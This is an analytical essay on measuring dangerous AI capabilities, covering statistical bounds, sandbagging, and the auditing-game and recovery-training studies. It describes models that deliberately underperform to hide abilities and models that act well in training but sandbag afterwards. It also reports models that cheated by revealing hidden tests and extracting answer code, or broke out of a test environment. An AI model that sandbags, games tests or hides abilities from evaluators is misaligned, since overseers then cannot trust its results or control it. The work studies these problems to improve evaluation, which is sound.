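### Detecting a capability without learning its extent

The formula also gives the chance that the tests find anything, which is 1 − F(0). The next table applies it to the case where the weaker tests' rate drops from 0.5 to 0.1 above level 6. Bova and colleagues do not report these figures, which are calculated from their distribution.

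| True level | Chance of detecting something | Average estimate | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 63% | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 86% | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 6 | 95% | 4.1 | 1.9 |
| 8 | 96% | 4.6 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 97% | 5.4 | 4.6 |

When the true level is 10, the tests detect some dangerous ability 97% of the time, but the average estimate is 5.4, barely above the threshold. About two thirds of the time, the estimate is 6 or lower. The tests are therefore excellent for checking whether the ability is present but badly misleading as a measure of how much of it there is.

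Better tests at low levels barely improve the estimate. Raising the rate below level 6 from 0.5 to 2 makes it practically certain that the tests will find something, yet the average estimate for a system at level 10 rises only to 6.4. Even perfect tests below level 6 would bring it no higher than 6.7. The remaining shortfall of 3.3 comes entirely from the top four levels, and only more tests there can reduce it.

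Thin testing also distorts the apparent speed of progress. As the true level goes from 2 to 6, the average estimate rises by 3.4. Over the next four levels it rises by only 1.3, so someone following the estimates would think that progress had slowed by more than half. In one of the paper's policy scenarios, funding for tests has fallen and measured danger is growing more slowly, and it is hard to tell whether the slowdown comes from the systems or the tests.

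### An upper bound from the same distribution

The estimate ŷ is a lower bound. Bova and colleagues leave an upper-bound estimator to future work, though they expect it to need only a minor change to their approach. The upper bound and the figures in this part are derived from their distribution and do not appear in the paper.

As with a success rate, the bound excludes every true level at which an estimate as low as the one observed would occur less than 5% of the time. The highest level that survives, U, is the one at which

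exp(−∫ r(u) du) = 0.05, where the integral runs from ŷ to U.

Taking logarithms shows that the upper bound is the level at which the integral of r, starting from ŷ, reaches ln 20, or about 3, which is the 3 in the rule of three. The integral up to a given level is the number of passed tests that evaluators would expect to see above ŷ if that level were the true one. They can exclude a level if they would have expected about three or more such passes and saw none.

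At a constant rate of 2, the bound is 1.5 levels above the estimate, so a null result puts a system below level 1.5. With weaker tests, at a constant rate of 0.5, the bound is 6 levels above the estimate, and a null result only puts a system below level 6. If the threshold is 5, the weaker tests cannot show that any system is below it, even one that fails everything.

When the rate falls from 2 to 0.1 above level 6, the bound behaves less smoothly.

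| Highest level detected (ŷ) | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 |
| 3.5 | 5.0 |
| 4.5 | 6.0 |
| 4.7 | 10.0 |
| 5.5 | none on the scale |

An estimate of 4.5 gives an upper bound of 6, but an estimate of 4.7 gives one of 10. With an estimate of 5.5, the total rate above it is 2 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.4, well short of 3, so the tests do not exclude any higher level on the scale. A system at level 10 is only a third less likely to produce an estimate of 5.5 than a system at level 6. A developer that "cannot rule out" a capability is in this position, and collecting more results below level 6 would not change it.

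Under this bound, evaluators can sometimes show that a system is below a threshold using only tests easier than the threshold. They need a total rate of 3 between ŷ and the threshold, and the evidence comes from the tests in that range that the system failed. Harder tests add nothing to this claim, because a system exactly at the threshold would fail them anyway. But only those harder tests can give a positive sign that a system has crossed the threshold.

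### The same problem with fossils and extinct birds

Biologists use very similar mathematics to estimate when a species went extinct. The last sighting is a lower bound on the extinction date, just as the highest test passed is a lower bound on danger, and the sighting rate plays the role of r. *Inferring species extinction from sighting data* (McCrea, Cheale and colleagues, 2024) reviews methods that turn a series of sightings into an upper confidence bound on that date. Some allow for a sighting rate that falls as the population shrinks, which corresponds to tests becoming scarce towards the top of the scale.

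Data that give no bound are familiar in extinction research. Roberts and Jarić (2016), in *Inferring extinction in North American and Hawaiian birds*, estimated extinction dates for 41 bird species and populations. For 14 of those they assessed, the 95% upper bound was later than the end of the observation period.

Palaeontologists have the reverse problem, because the oldest known fossil gives a minimum age for a group of animals and they want a maximum. Laurin (2012), in *Recent progress in paleontological methods for dating the Tree of Life*, calls estimating the maximum age arguably the field's greatest remaining methodological problem. One approach he reviews allows the chance of discovery to change over time, but researchers must obtain the curve of that chance independently of the fossils. If they derived it from the finds themselves, it would fall to zero before the date of the oldest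 one, and they could not calculate an interval for the group's age.

The same is true of the sensitivity rate, r. The only part of r that affects the upper bound is the part above the highest level detected, where there are no successes from which to estimate it. Independent information can also be hard to find. For frogs, salamanders and their relatives, Laurin reports that the exposed area of suitable rock, a natural guess, explained less than 6% of the variation in finds over time, while a simple model of how the group diversified explained more than 86%. The choice had a large effect on the result, and a version that assumed no diversification produced an interval he calls ridiculously short.

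### What happens when the assumptions fail

Suppose evaluators believe the rate is 2 everywhere, when it actually drops to 0.1 above level 6. They add 1.5 to their estimate and report the result as a 95% upper bound. For a system at level 10, the reported bound would be below the true level 86% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. The evaluators couldn't detect the error from the test results, because they would also expect a string of failures at high levels from a system that was not very dangerous.

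Bova and colleagues acknowledge that r is hard to know. They looked at published evaluations by Apollo Research, which tested whether systems pursue their own goals deceptively, and by METR, which tests how well AI systems work on their own. Apollo reported how often systems behaved deceptively in several families of tasks, and METR reported pass rates and partial progress on software and research tasks. Neither kind of figure translates into a sensitivity rate. Evaluators would need experiments that calibrate each test to get one, and Bova and colleagues leave a full case study to later work.

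The model also makes the strong assumption that tests can be ordered by danger on a single scale. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) covers tests as different as knowledge questions and trials of human uplift, and it is not obvious how to rank a hard virology question against a moderately easy laboratory trial. If hacking consists of several separate abilities, failures at middle levels are not evidence against an ability at the top, and the upper bound, which relies on such failures, would be too low. Bova and colleagues point out that the greatest risks may come from combinations of abilities, and they list extending the model to several related scales as an open question.

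The theory also assumes there are no false positives. Because the estimate is the highest level detected, one false pass is enough to set it. If tests above a system's true level produced false passes at a rate of 0.05 per level, a system at level 2 would appear to have crossed the threshold of 5 about 22% of the time. A success at level 9 would also be hard to interpret, because the true detection rate there is only 0.1, so there would be one false pass for every two genuine ones. Evaluators can remove many of these errors by checking surprising successes by hand, which is usually much easier than checking every failure.

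Biologists have found it awkward to remove uncertain observations, though. Roberts and Jarić found that allowing for doubtful sightings could move an estimated extinction date closer to the last sighting or further from it. McCrea and colleagues describe two plausible ways of treating doubtful sightings of the ivory-billed woodpecker that led to different conclusions about whether it was extinct. They add that sighting data alone cannot show whether a method's assumptions are valid.

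A less obvious assumption is that if a system fails a test within its reach, every later system will fail that test too, so only tests between the old true level and the new one provide new information. Bova and colleagues adopt this mainly to simplify the calculations, and mention an alternative in which each new system gets another chance at the tests above the current estimate. With the weaker tests and the drop above level 6, the chance of missing the threshold was 41%. If evaluators instead tested a new system at each of levels 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10, and each attempt were independent, the chance would be 3%.

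The smaller figure is valid only if the attempts are independent, but a broken test or missing software would hold back each new system in the same way.

Finally, the rate of missed detections depends on the level of the test and not on how far the system is above it. Item response theory predicts that a system far above a task will almost always pass it. If that is right, a system at level 10 would hardly ever fail all the tests around levels 5 and 6, and the 41% is too pessimistic. The shortfall is less affected, since even perfect tests below level 6 leave an average estimate of 6.7. Bova and colleagues accept that this rate may grow or shrink as systems improve, and that their formula would need to change to allow for it.

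### Dividing tests between the frontier and the threshold

Bova and colleagues advise evaluators with a limited budget to test both near their current estimate of danger and near a threshold that may still be some way off. If evaluators test only near the current estimate, their estimates fall further below the actual danger, because they choose each new test using earlier estimates that were already too low. If they test only near the threshold, they may not see systems approaching it. They could then be unprepared when one crosses, or cut spending on tests because nothing seems to be happening. Harm may also begin below the threshold if it is set too high.

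The table gives rough estimates from the formula for three ways to allocate the same total, an average rate of 1 per level, with the threshold again at 5. These are also calculations from the distribution, not results from the paper.

| Where the tests are | Shortfall at true level 4 | Shortfall at true level 7 | Chance of missing the threshold at level 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly over the scale | 1.0 | 1.0 | 14% |
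| All below the threshold | 0.5 | 2.5 | 100% |
| All above the threshold | 4.0 | 0.6 | 2% |

The even spread avoids the worst results, though it is never the best arrangement for any particular true level, so it is a reasonable choice when evaluators do not know a system's level. If they were sure the system was near level 4, they would do better to test below the threshold.

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful* (2025) gives slightly different advice, which is to test at the critical level and within a certain margin of it. In this model, tests just below the critical level help show that a system has not reached it, and tests just above help catch one that has. For a 95% bound, the margin below the critical level must be wide enough for the rate across it to total about 3. That takes 1.5 levels at a rate of 2 per level, and six levels at a rate of 0.5. Tests further down are still useful for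 seeing a trend.

The comparison of the three arrangements starts from the same assumption as Bova and colleagues, that a given sensitivity rate takes the same effort to reach at every level. This probably understates the effort needed at high levels. Bova and colleagues add that delay makes the problem worse, because evaluators who start late have to reach the same sensitivity in less time and with less information about how fast danger is rising.

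### Forecasting lags from real costs

A later study, *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025), replaces the assumed sensitivity rates with data on cost and ability. It uses METR's results on software tasks, where a task's difficulty is measured by how long it takes a person. Bova projected the length of task that AI systems can complete with a 50% success rate, which had been doubling about every seven months, and simulated an evaluation every three months from 2025 to 2030. The threshold was a task length of 2^20 seconds, or roughly two weeks.

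In METR's data, the cost of running a task about doubled whenever its length doubled. A full evaluation in the simulation ranged from tasks that a system passes 90% of the time to tasks that it passes 10% of the time. When the budget was too small for this, evaluators dropped the hardest tasks first. In a wide range of tasks, about half of the money therefore goes to the top doubling of length, meaning the tasks more than half as long as the longest one. Halving the budget would remove roughly that one doubling, and cutting it to a tenth would remove a little over three doublings.

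Bova compared two ways of turning the results into an estimate. The first, meant to resemble current practice, was a weighted score that adds up the success rates at each level and gives harder levels more weight. It worked well only with close to a full budget. With smaller budgets, it detected the crossing later and was increasingly likely not to detect it before 2030. The second fitted a logistic curve to the results, as METR does, and read the system's ability from the curve. Bova recommends this method because it detected the crossing at about the right time even with a much smaller budget.

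The curve does better because, as with a graded set of tasks, it predicts performance on hard tasks from results on easier ones. A weighted score gives a system no credit for tasks missing from the test, much as ŷ cannot exceed the hardest test passed. Fitting a curve can avoid this shortfall, but the simulation was an easy test of the method because the simulated systems succeeded and failed according to a logistic curve, exactly the shape the method assumes. Bova also gave every system the same slope, although the slopes in the real data varied considerably.

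The projected pace of one doubling every seven months also looks too slow now, at least for hacking. AISI reports that, in its narrow set of cyber tests, the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete on their own has been doubling every few months, and that the doubling has sped up. Evaluators who relied on the seven-month trend would choose tasks that were too easy and run out of hard tests sooner than planned.

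## When greater capability makes the test less likely to notice it

In the model by Bova and colleagues, a shortage of hard tests makes a strong system look weaker than it is. But as the true level of capability rises, the average estimate does not fall and a null result becomes less likely, because a stronger system can still pass all the easier tests.

This no longer holds if greater capability makes all the tests less sensitive. A system that sandbags, meaning it recognises an evaluation and deliberately does badly, can fail tests that a much weaker, honest system would pass, and so appear less capable than that system.

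Bova and colleagues don't simulate tests that become less sensitive as capability grows, but they describe how this could happen with a skill such as deception. At first a system can deceive only in favourable situations, so evaluators have to try many situations to find the ability. As the system improves, it deceives in more settings and the test's sensitivity rises. Sensitivity may fall again once the system can deceive the evaluators during the test itself. Training could add to the problem, because developers who suppress behaviour that looks dangerous may end up with models that have much the same abilities but are harder to catch. Evaluators could then see scores fall and conclude that systems were becoming safer when they were becoming more dangerous.

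### A null result that fits two levels

Suppose the sensitivity rate depends on the system being tested but is the same for every test within that system's reach. The chance of a null result, in which the system passes no tests, is then e^(−rate × level). In the table, which uses invented numbers, the rate first rises with the level and then falls as the system starts to conceal what it can do.

| True level | Sensitivity rate | Chance of a null result | Average estimate |
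|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 14% | 0.6 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.01% | 2.7 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.7% | 4.0 |
| 7 | 0.3 | 12% | 4.1 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 41% | 3.1 |

A concealing system at level 9 produces a null result three times as often as an honest system at level 1. By the usual 5% standard, a null result rules out levels 3 and 5 but not levels 1, 7 or 9, so it fits two separate ranges of capability. Evaluators who assumed a rate of 2 for every system would report an upper bound of 1.5 and miss the higher range. Positive results are also misleading here, because the average estimate for the system at level 9 is not much higher than for the one at level 3.

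More testing can at first make the problem worse. If evaluators doubled the number of tests at every level, the chance of a null result would fall to 1.8% at level 1 and 17% at level 9. A null result would then rule out the weak system but not the strong one. Ruling out level 9 as well would take 3.3 times the original number of tests, provided each new test gives an independent chance of catching the system. Extra tests would not help against a system that conceals its capability consistently, because it would conceal it in the new tests too.

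The null result is more worrying if concealment was already plausible. Suppose evaluators consider only the systems at levels 1 and 9. If they gave the concealing system a probability of 10% before the test, the null result raises it to 25%. If they gave it 0.1%, the null result raises it only to 0.3%, and the tested system is still far more likely to be weak.

Medical laboratories have a similar problem, called the hook effect. Some blood tests measure a hormone with two antibodies, one that holds the hormone in place and one that carries a signal, and the signal counts only when both attach to the same molecule. When there is far too much hormone, the two antibodies mostly attach to different molecules and the reading drops. A low reading can therefore mean very little hormone or far too much. To tell which, laboratories dilute the sample and test again. The reading falls if there was little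 hormone and rises if there was far too much. The parallel is only in the shape of the response, since the blood test involves no deliberate concealment. But it suggests that evaluators need some change to the model that would lower its score if it had been showing its full ability and raise its score if it had been concealing some.

### Whether behaviour can show that an ability is missing

Barnett and Thiergart argued that tests give no upper bound on a model's abilities because someone may always find a better way to draw them out. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, reaches a similar conclusion by studying the evaluator. The argument, called a partition theory, starts from the premise that an agent that can tell two things apart may choose to treat them alike, but an agent that cannot has to.

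In the theory, an agent's perception divides all possible inputs into cells, and the agent cannot distinguish two inputs in the same cell. This division is the agent's partition. One agent is at least as sharp as another if it separates every pair of inputs that the other separates. Mahran expects that usually neither of two agents is sharper, because each misses distinctions that the other makes. The theory's one axiom is that an agent's reply depends on the input only through its cell. This applies to evaluators too, so their verdicts cannot depend on differences they do not perceive.

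Mahran illustrates the theory with a judge who marks worked solutions but reads only the final answer. Each solution has valid or flawed reasoning and a final answer from 0 to 9, so there are 20 possible solutions. In an "echo test," the judge sends a solution and accepts any reply that looks the same to the judge, which here means any solution with the same final answer.

An examinee that reads both the reasoning and the answer can pass on all 20 solutions, but so can one that reads only the answer, and the judge cannot tell them apart. An examinee that misreads every 8 as a 3 gives the same reply to an 8 as to a 3, so it must fail on at least one of them if the judge tries both. Mahran proves that no other test this judge could grade would reveal more about which distinctions an examinee can make. Passing therefore sets a lower bound on the examinee's sharpness, and the judge's sharpness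 limits how high that bound can be.

Failing a test sets an upper bound on an examinee's ability only if the examinee cooperates, which in the theory means that it passes whenever it can. An examinee that can read an 8 could still report a 3. Mahran concludes that a developer who argues from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability has to assume that the model cooperated.

In the mock network test, a capable model that imitated a weaker one exactly would produce the same 50 failures, and neither more attempts nor a better judge would tell them apart. If the imitation is imperfect, a sharper evaluator may notice where the two models differ. But this difference shows only that the model isn't the weaker one, and it could just as well be some other honest model. Evaluators need an assumption about how honest models behave before they can call a difference suspicious.

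The theory also predicts false alarms. If evaluators treat failing the echo test as a sign of concealment and try every input, they will flag every model that honestly misses a distinction the judge makes, but no concealing model that passes as the judge's equal.

#### How much the theory proves

The proofs establish that a concealing behaviour exists, but not that a model could work it out or would want to. To imitate a weaker model, a system has to know how that model behaves, which is presumably harder over a long intrusion into a network than on a multiple-choice question. Mahran discusses an experiment by Li and colleagues in which models had to underperform while a monitor read their reasoning and answers. Among the attempts that did lower the score, the monitor approved 2–6% when the models did not know about it and 16–36% when they did, so it caught most of the attempts in both cases.

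The theory is also about telling inputs apart, which is necessary for skill but not sufficient. A system that can copy its input word for word passes the echo test without being competent at anything. Most language models can do this, so the theorem about exposing examinees that miss distinctions has limited use for them. For dangerous capabilities, the relevant part is the point about imitation, which hardly needs a theory because two models that behave identically must produce identical evidence.

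The results are also tidier than practice because they assume that the examinee has no memory from one question to the next, that it either tells two inputs apart or does not, and that the evaluator can try every input. If replies are random, an examinee that confuses two inputs can pass on both up to a quarter of the time, though repeating each question m times reduces this to at most 4^(−m). Mahran does not calculate how many questions evaluators would need to find a confused pair when they cannot try every input.

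Adding another monitor helps only if it can distinguish cases that the existing monitors cannot, so two copies of the same judge are no better than one. If a model controls one source of information, such as its written reasoning, it can hide only what all the other sources miss, provided that evaluators check the sources against one another and the model cannot affect the others. For the mock network, a log of commands that the model cannot edit would meet the second condition, but an explanation written by the model would not.

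#### Predictions

Mahran offers three predictions for others to test. One is that when a model is already imitating a weaker one, giving it better tools or a larger budget will not make the concealment easier to detect, but improving the evaluator may. Ordinary weak elicitation is different, because the natural remedy there is to put more effort into the model. The prediction does not cover cases where the extra effort breaks the concealment.

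Adding random noise to a model's weights could work somewhat like diluting a blood sample. Tice and colleagues found that noise usually lowers an honest model's score but can raise a sandbagging model's score. When they instructed models to underperform, noise raised the score significantly in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark. Mahran suggests that concealment breaks first because it depends on a smaller part of the model than the skill does. If so, the noisy model should give the same answers it would have given honestly, not just get a similar score. The improvement should also shrink on tasks that need more layers of processing, because noise would damage the skill sooner. The method could then be weakest on the complex tasks that matter most for dangerous capabilities.

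The last prediction is about models that hide messages in their output. If training teaches a model to hide messages from a monitor that scores each output, the messages should leave every output's score unchanged, not just the overall spread of scores. A second monitor that looks for different things might still detect them.

### A blinded search for sandbagging models

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic used to test how well people can find sandbagging when they don't know where it is. The game had two teams of three or four people, and the red team prepared five language models. Two of the models, Cedar and Oak, did worse on certain tests unless the input contained a password, which let the researchers confirm that the models had the ability. Cedar underperformed on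 many tests by imitating a smaller model, while Oak did so only on capture-the-flag hacking challenges.

The other three models were benign, but the red team made them look suspicious. Baobab overused double negatives, Maple sometimes switched languages while reasoning, and Yew was a small model padded to look like a larger one. The blue team had to estimate how likely each model was to be sandbagging, without knowing how the red team had made any of them. The blue team also had a small model that it knew to be honest, for comparison.

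In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, which are detectors that read a model's internal activity. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models on up to 16 correct demonstrations. To win, it had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% to both sandbagging models and 50% or less to every benign model, with understandable evidence.

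| Model | Truth | Blue team's probability of sandbagging, phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking tests | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. In the first phase it caught one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly accused all three benign ones, so it accused benign models at a higher rate than sandbagging ones. It wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Taylor and colleagues think the team probably exaggerated its probabilities because of the rules for winning, but its ranking of the models was still poor.

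Cedar's transcripts contained nothing suspicious, because its mistakes resembled those of a real weaker model. Yew looked suspicious because the blue team expected more from a model of its apparent size and noticed it repeating commands that had already failed. The blue team therefore flagged an honest weak model and cleared a good imitator, which is the kind of error Mahran describes. The game does not really test the theory, though, since some of the false alarms came from odd habits the red team had added on purpose.

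Prompts were just as unreliable. The team tried sixteen system prompts and worked examples, expecting sandbagging models to improve more than benign ones. But some benign models improved more than Cedar, occasionally after prompts irrelevant to the task. Probes did better, giving raised readings for Cedar across many tests. But double negatives also raised their readings, and the team did not trust the probes enough to rely on them.

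The outcome depended heavily on how hard the red team tried. In an earlier trial game with simpler models, the blue team identified one of two sandbagging models and accused none of the benign ones. Models also seem to have become better at imitating weaker ones. Earlier, *AI Sandbagging* (van der Weij, 2025) reported only mediocre success at training a model to give the answers a weaker model would give.

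The game used only one blue team and ten models, including those from the trial, so it cannot provide reliable error rates. The red team also trained the underperformance directly into its models. A model might be easier to catch if it had to reason in writing about when to underperform, and harder to catch if it adapted to the investigation.

### Recovering the hidden performance

Training was the blue team's best method. The team trained Cedar on one correct answer to a test question, repeated many times, and Cedar's scores rose above the level the password had unlocked. This convinced the team that Cedar was sandbagging. The team ran out of time to do the same for Oak on the hacking challenges, which is partly why it became less suspicious of Oak.

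When the researchers tried this after the game, training on one demonstration raised Oak's hacking score by about 35 percentage points, which would probably have exposed its sandbagging. But the password raised the score by only 13 points, so the training had improved Oak well beyond the performance it was hiding. Anyone who treated the whole gain as hidden ability would have overestimated that ability nearly threefold.

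Honest models improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on a set of hard science questions, and the honest comparison model gained 10 on a set of reasoning tasks, so a gain of that size does not prove sandbagging. The size of the gain may matter more than its cause when deciding on safeguards. If a single demonstration makes a model dangerous, anyone who can train the model can exploit that, whether it had been sandbagging or had nearly learned the skill.

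Training the sandbagging models to stop refusing requests did not improve their performance, so evaluators who test a version that does not refuse have dealt with refusals but not with sandbagging. Training on a different task helped with Cedar, which underperformed broadly, but did not help against selective sandbagging like Oak's.

A single correct demonstration is easy to obtain for a science question but may be impossible for an attack that nobody has carried out. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally...* describes a study in which Ryd and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when trainers have only weaker models to use as teachers. They trained gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model, to give plausible but wrong answers up to 90% of the time when instructed. A blue team then tried to restore its performance on olympiad mathematics, science questions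 and programming. The blue team had ten verified answers and two weaker models as teachers, GPT-4o-mini and the much weaker Llama 3.1-8B. The red team knew the training methods in advance and could prepare the model to resist them.

| Training method | Share of full performance recovered |
|---|---|
| Imitating GPT-4o-mini's answers | 85–94% |
| Imitating Llama 3.1-8B's answers, mathematics | 40% |
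| Imitating ten verified answers | 83–99% |
| Imitating a weaker model, then reinforcement learning | 88–99% |
| The same with Llama 3.1-8B, when the model can recognise training | 36% in mathematics, 60% in science |

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers that a grader approves, almost always failed when used alone. With a weak grader, the model learned to write more convincing wrong answers. With only the ten verified answers, the model never produced a correct answer, so there was nothing to reward. After the model was trained to imitate a weaker one, it began to give some correct answers, which reinforcement learning could then build on.

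The last row shows the main weakness. When the model could tell training from real use, it sometimes learned to answer correctly during training and went back to sandbagging afterwards. Recovery fell from 88% to 36% in mathematics and from 99% to 60% in science. If a model gets better at recognising its situation, a test could therefore become less sensitive and the best remedy less effective. Evaluators can try to make training and use look identical to the model, but they would have to rely on their own judgement that it can't tell them apart.

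Both studies used artificial sandbagging models, so their recovery rates are limited evidence about real ones. Ryd and colleagues produced the behaviour with narrow training, so it may be shallower than concealment that develops by itself. Taylor and colleagues likewise warn that models with passwords may be easier to restore. The recovery study used short, single-step tasks, whereas a model breaking into a network has many chances to make a small, believable mistake. Successful recovery raises the lower bound on a model's ability. When training recovers nothing, evaluators still can't tell whether the ability is absent or the training failed.

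### Whether deployed models do this

A model can sandbag without having aims of its own. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 risk report says that people could instruct a model to do badly on dangerous-capability tests, or that the model could choose to. It might do so because it is reluctant to behave dishonestly, or because it wants to improve its chances of release or reduce monitoring. Taylor and colleagues add that developers could cause sandbagging by accident, for instance by trying to remove a dangerous skill but only suppressing it in some situations.

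Released models have sandbagged in constructed scenarios. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reported that GPT-5, released in August 2025, underperformed in evaluations to avoid losing capabilities it needed for a long-term goal. The scenario gave the model a reason to underperform, so the result shows that it could act on such a reason, not that it hid anything in ordinary capability tests.

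Apollo's results for a later model, GPT-5.5, were more reassuring. According to OpenAI's system card, GPT-5.5 was the first OpenAI model not to sandbag on any of the tasks Apollo uses to test for this kind of delayed subversion. It answered every question correctly in two question sets, and it scored 99.6% on a further test that gave it a reason to score below 50%. However, in 52% of the samples where it had that reason, the model wrote that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

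GPT-5.5 almost never underperformed in samples where it did not mention an evaluation, which is some evidence against the explanation that it behaved well because it recognised the test. Even if all its wrong answers came from these samples, which were 48% of the total, its accuracy in them would still have been about 99%. But this calculation cannot rule out that the model recognised the test without writing that down.

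The same doubt applies to apparent improvements. Forkast reported that Apollo Research found written signs of test awareness in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The 52% for GPT-5.5 comes from one condition of one test, so it need not match the 43%. GPT-5.6 Sol may have recognised fewer tests, or it may have mentioned recognising them less often. Apollo says in *Scheming research* that it found no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models it was compared with. That finding also relies on how the models behaved in tests.

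METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial situational awareness and reasoned about the evaluation environment. It warned that further training might simply make models better at evading monitoring, and that outside evaluators cannot check for this before release without deep access to the developer's internal systems. OpenAI has found that even a model's written reasoning may not reveal whether it thinks it is being evaluated. Late in one training run, the model's reasoning about how its tests and training worked had become so elaborate that the researchers struggled to tell.

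In its risk report, Anthropic accepts that models may recognise evaluations more consistently than researchers believe, since the methods for measuring this are imperfect. Anthropic is acknowledging uncertainty here, not reporting that a model concealed a dangerous ability. For hacking, the Hugging Face incident in July 2026 suggests the opposite of concealment, because OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment to try to score higher. OpenAI did not conclude that the models knew they were in a test. A model that does this to pass a test is clearly not holding back on it, though it might have different incentives on another.

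The evidence for sandbagging on real tests of dangerous capabilities is currently weak, and a low score is more likely to reflect limited ability or poor elicitation. But evaluators cannot use good behaviour on a sandbagging test to dismiss the higher range in the two-range example, because a model that recognises capability tests could recognise the sandbagging test too. Models built for research can conceal abilities from skilled investigators, and released models often recognise tests, but nobody has shown a released model doing both to hide a dangerous ability.

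Anthropic is trying to make its evaluations more realistic by basing scenarios on transcripts of real internal work and running them on realistic infrastructure. It also plans to keep other evidence that does not depend on realistic tests, such as monitoring models in use. Monitoring can reveal an ability that a model hid during testing, but only once the model starts to use it.

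## What attempts to measure the amount have found

Even if evaluators could be sure that a model was not holding back, they would still have to turn its test results into an amount. Researchers have now made at least one serious attempt to measure each meaning of "how much". METR measures level by the length of the tasks a model can complete. AISI has measured success rates on a mock network attack. Hong and colleagues ran the laboratory trial of uplift with 153 novices, published in February 2026.

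### Level, measured in human working time

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's measure, the 50% time horizon. This is the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. OpenAI's o3, one of the strongest models when the paper appeared, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works, and models usually finish several times faster than people.

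METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it obtains the figure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. A model then makes six independent attempts at each task. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results, which can be written as

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × log₂(h/t))),

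where P is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the model's horizon and a sets how fast success falls each time the task length doubles. When t equals h, P is 50%. This is the curve from item response theory, with human time as the measure of difficulty. Human times let METR place a task that no model has ever passed, which is impossible when evaluators estimate difficulty from models' own scores.

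Suppose a model has a horizon of two hours and a is 0.7. The curve predicts that it completes 33% of four-hour tasks, 20% of eight-hour tasks and 11% of 16-hour tasks. Its success rate would fall to 1% only for tasks that take a person about 190 hours. A two-hour horizon, the length at which the model succeeds half the time, is therefore a poor basis for claiming that it cannot do a day's work. A developer making that claim would need to know the length at which success becomes rare. METR's suite has no tasks near 190 hours, so that part of the curve is extrapolation.

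METR does not report a 99% time horizon, which would be the length of task, in human working time, that a model is predicted to complete 99% of the time. Measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could change the result.

The 50% success rate is also an average over tasks on which a model performs very differently. GPT-5's horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A dangerous task that takes a person two hours could belong to any of these groups, and the horizon doesn't indicate which.

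Equal multiples of human time may not be equal steps in ability either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for AI was almost flat across tasks that take humans between two and 30 minutes, and rose almost evenly elsewhere. Going from three minutes to 30 is thus much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. The horizon rose from about four minutes for GPT-4 to about 40 for o1. Much of that gain fell in the flat region, so it may have taken less improvement than later tenfold gains.

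### Running out of long tasks

The version of the suite that METR has used since January 2026 has 228 tasks. According to METR (2026), 31 of them take a person eight hours or more, but METR has measured human times for only five of these. The other 26 times are estimates, so the scale is least certain at the task lengths needed to measure the strongest models.

In February 2026, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of five to 66 hours. The estimate was twice that for GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that METR needs tasks a model fails as well as tasks it passes, and that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. Lee concludes that the new model was clearly better than its predecessors, but that nobody could say by how much, or whether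 progress had really sped up.

METR gave Claude Mythos Preview a time horizon of "at least 16 hours", with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of METR's 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer. If we treat those five as a random sample of such tasks, a model that passed all five every time could be said with 95% confidence only to be able to pass at least 55% of such tasks. A model that failed all five could still be able to pass up to 45%. More attempts at the same five tasks would not narrow these limits much, just as 50 attempts on one network reveal little about other networks.

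The data do not exclude a horizon below 16 hours, despite the words "at least", because the lower end of the interval is 8.5 hours. On the day it added Mythos Preview, METR also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The result is good evidence that the model's horizon on these tasks is longer than four hours, so a four-hour threshold would have been easy to apply. It could not show whether the model was above or below a 40-hour threshold. The interval covers 2.7 doublings, which is almost 11 months of progress if horizons double every four months.

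### What cheating does to the estimate

A time horizon relies on genuine passes, just as the theory of Bova and colleagues assumes that a system never passes a test above its true level. METR counts exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids as cheating. It detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same supporting software. On one task, the model revealed the hidden tests by concealing code in its intermediate submissions. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

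METR calculated the horizon in three ways from the same runs.

| Treatment of cheating | What it takes for granted | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | The model could not have solved the task honestly | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
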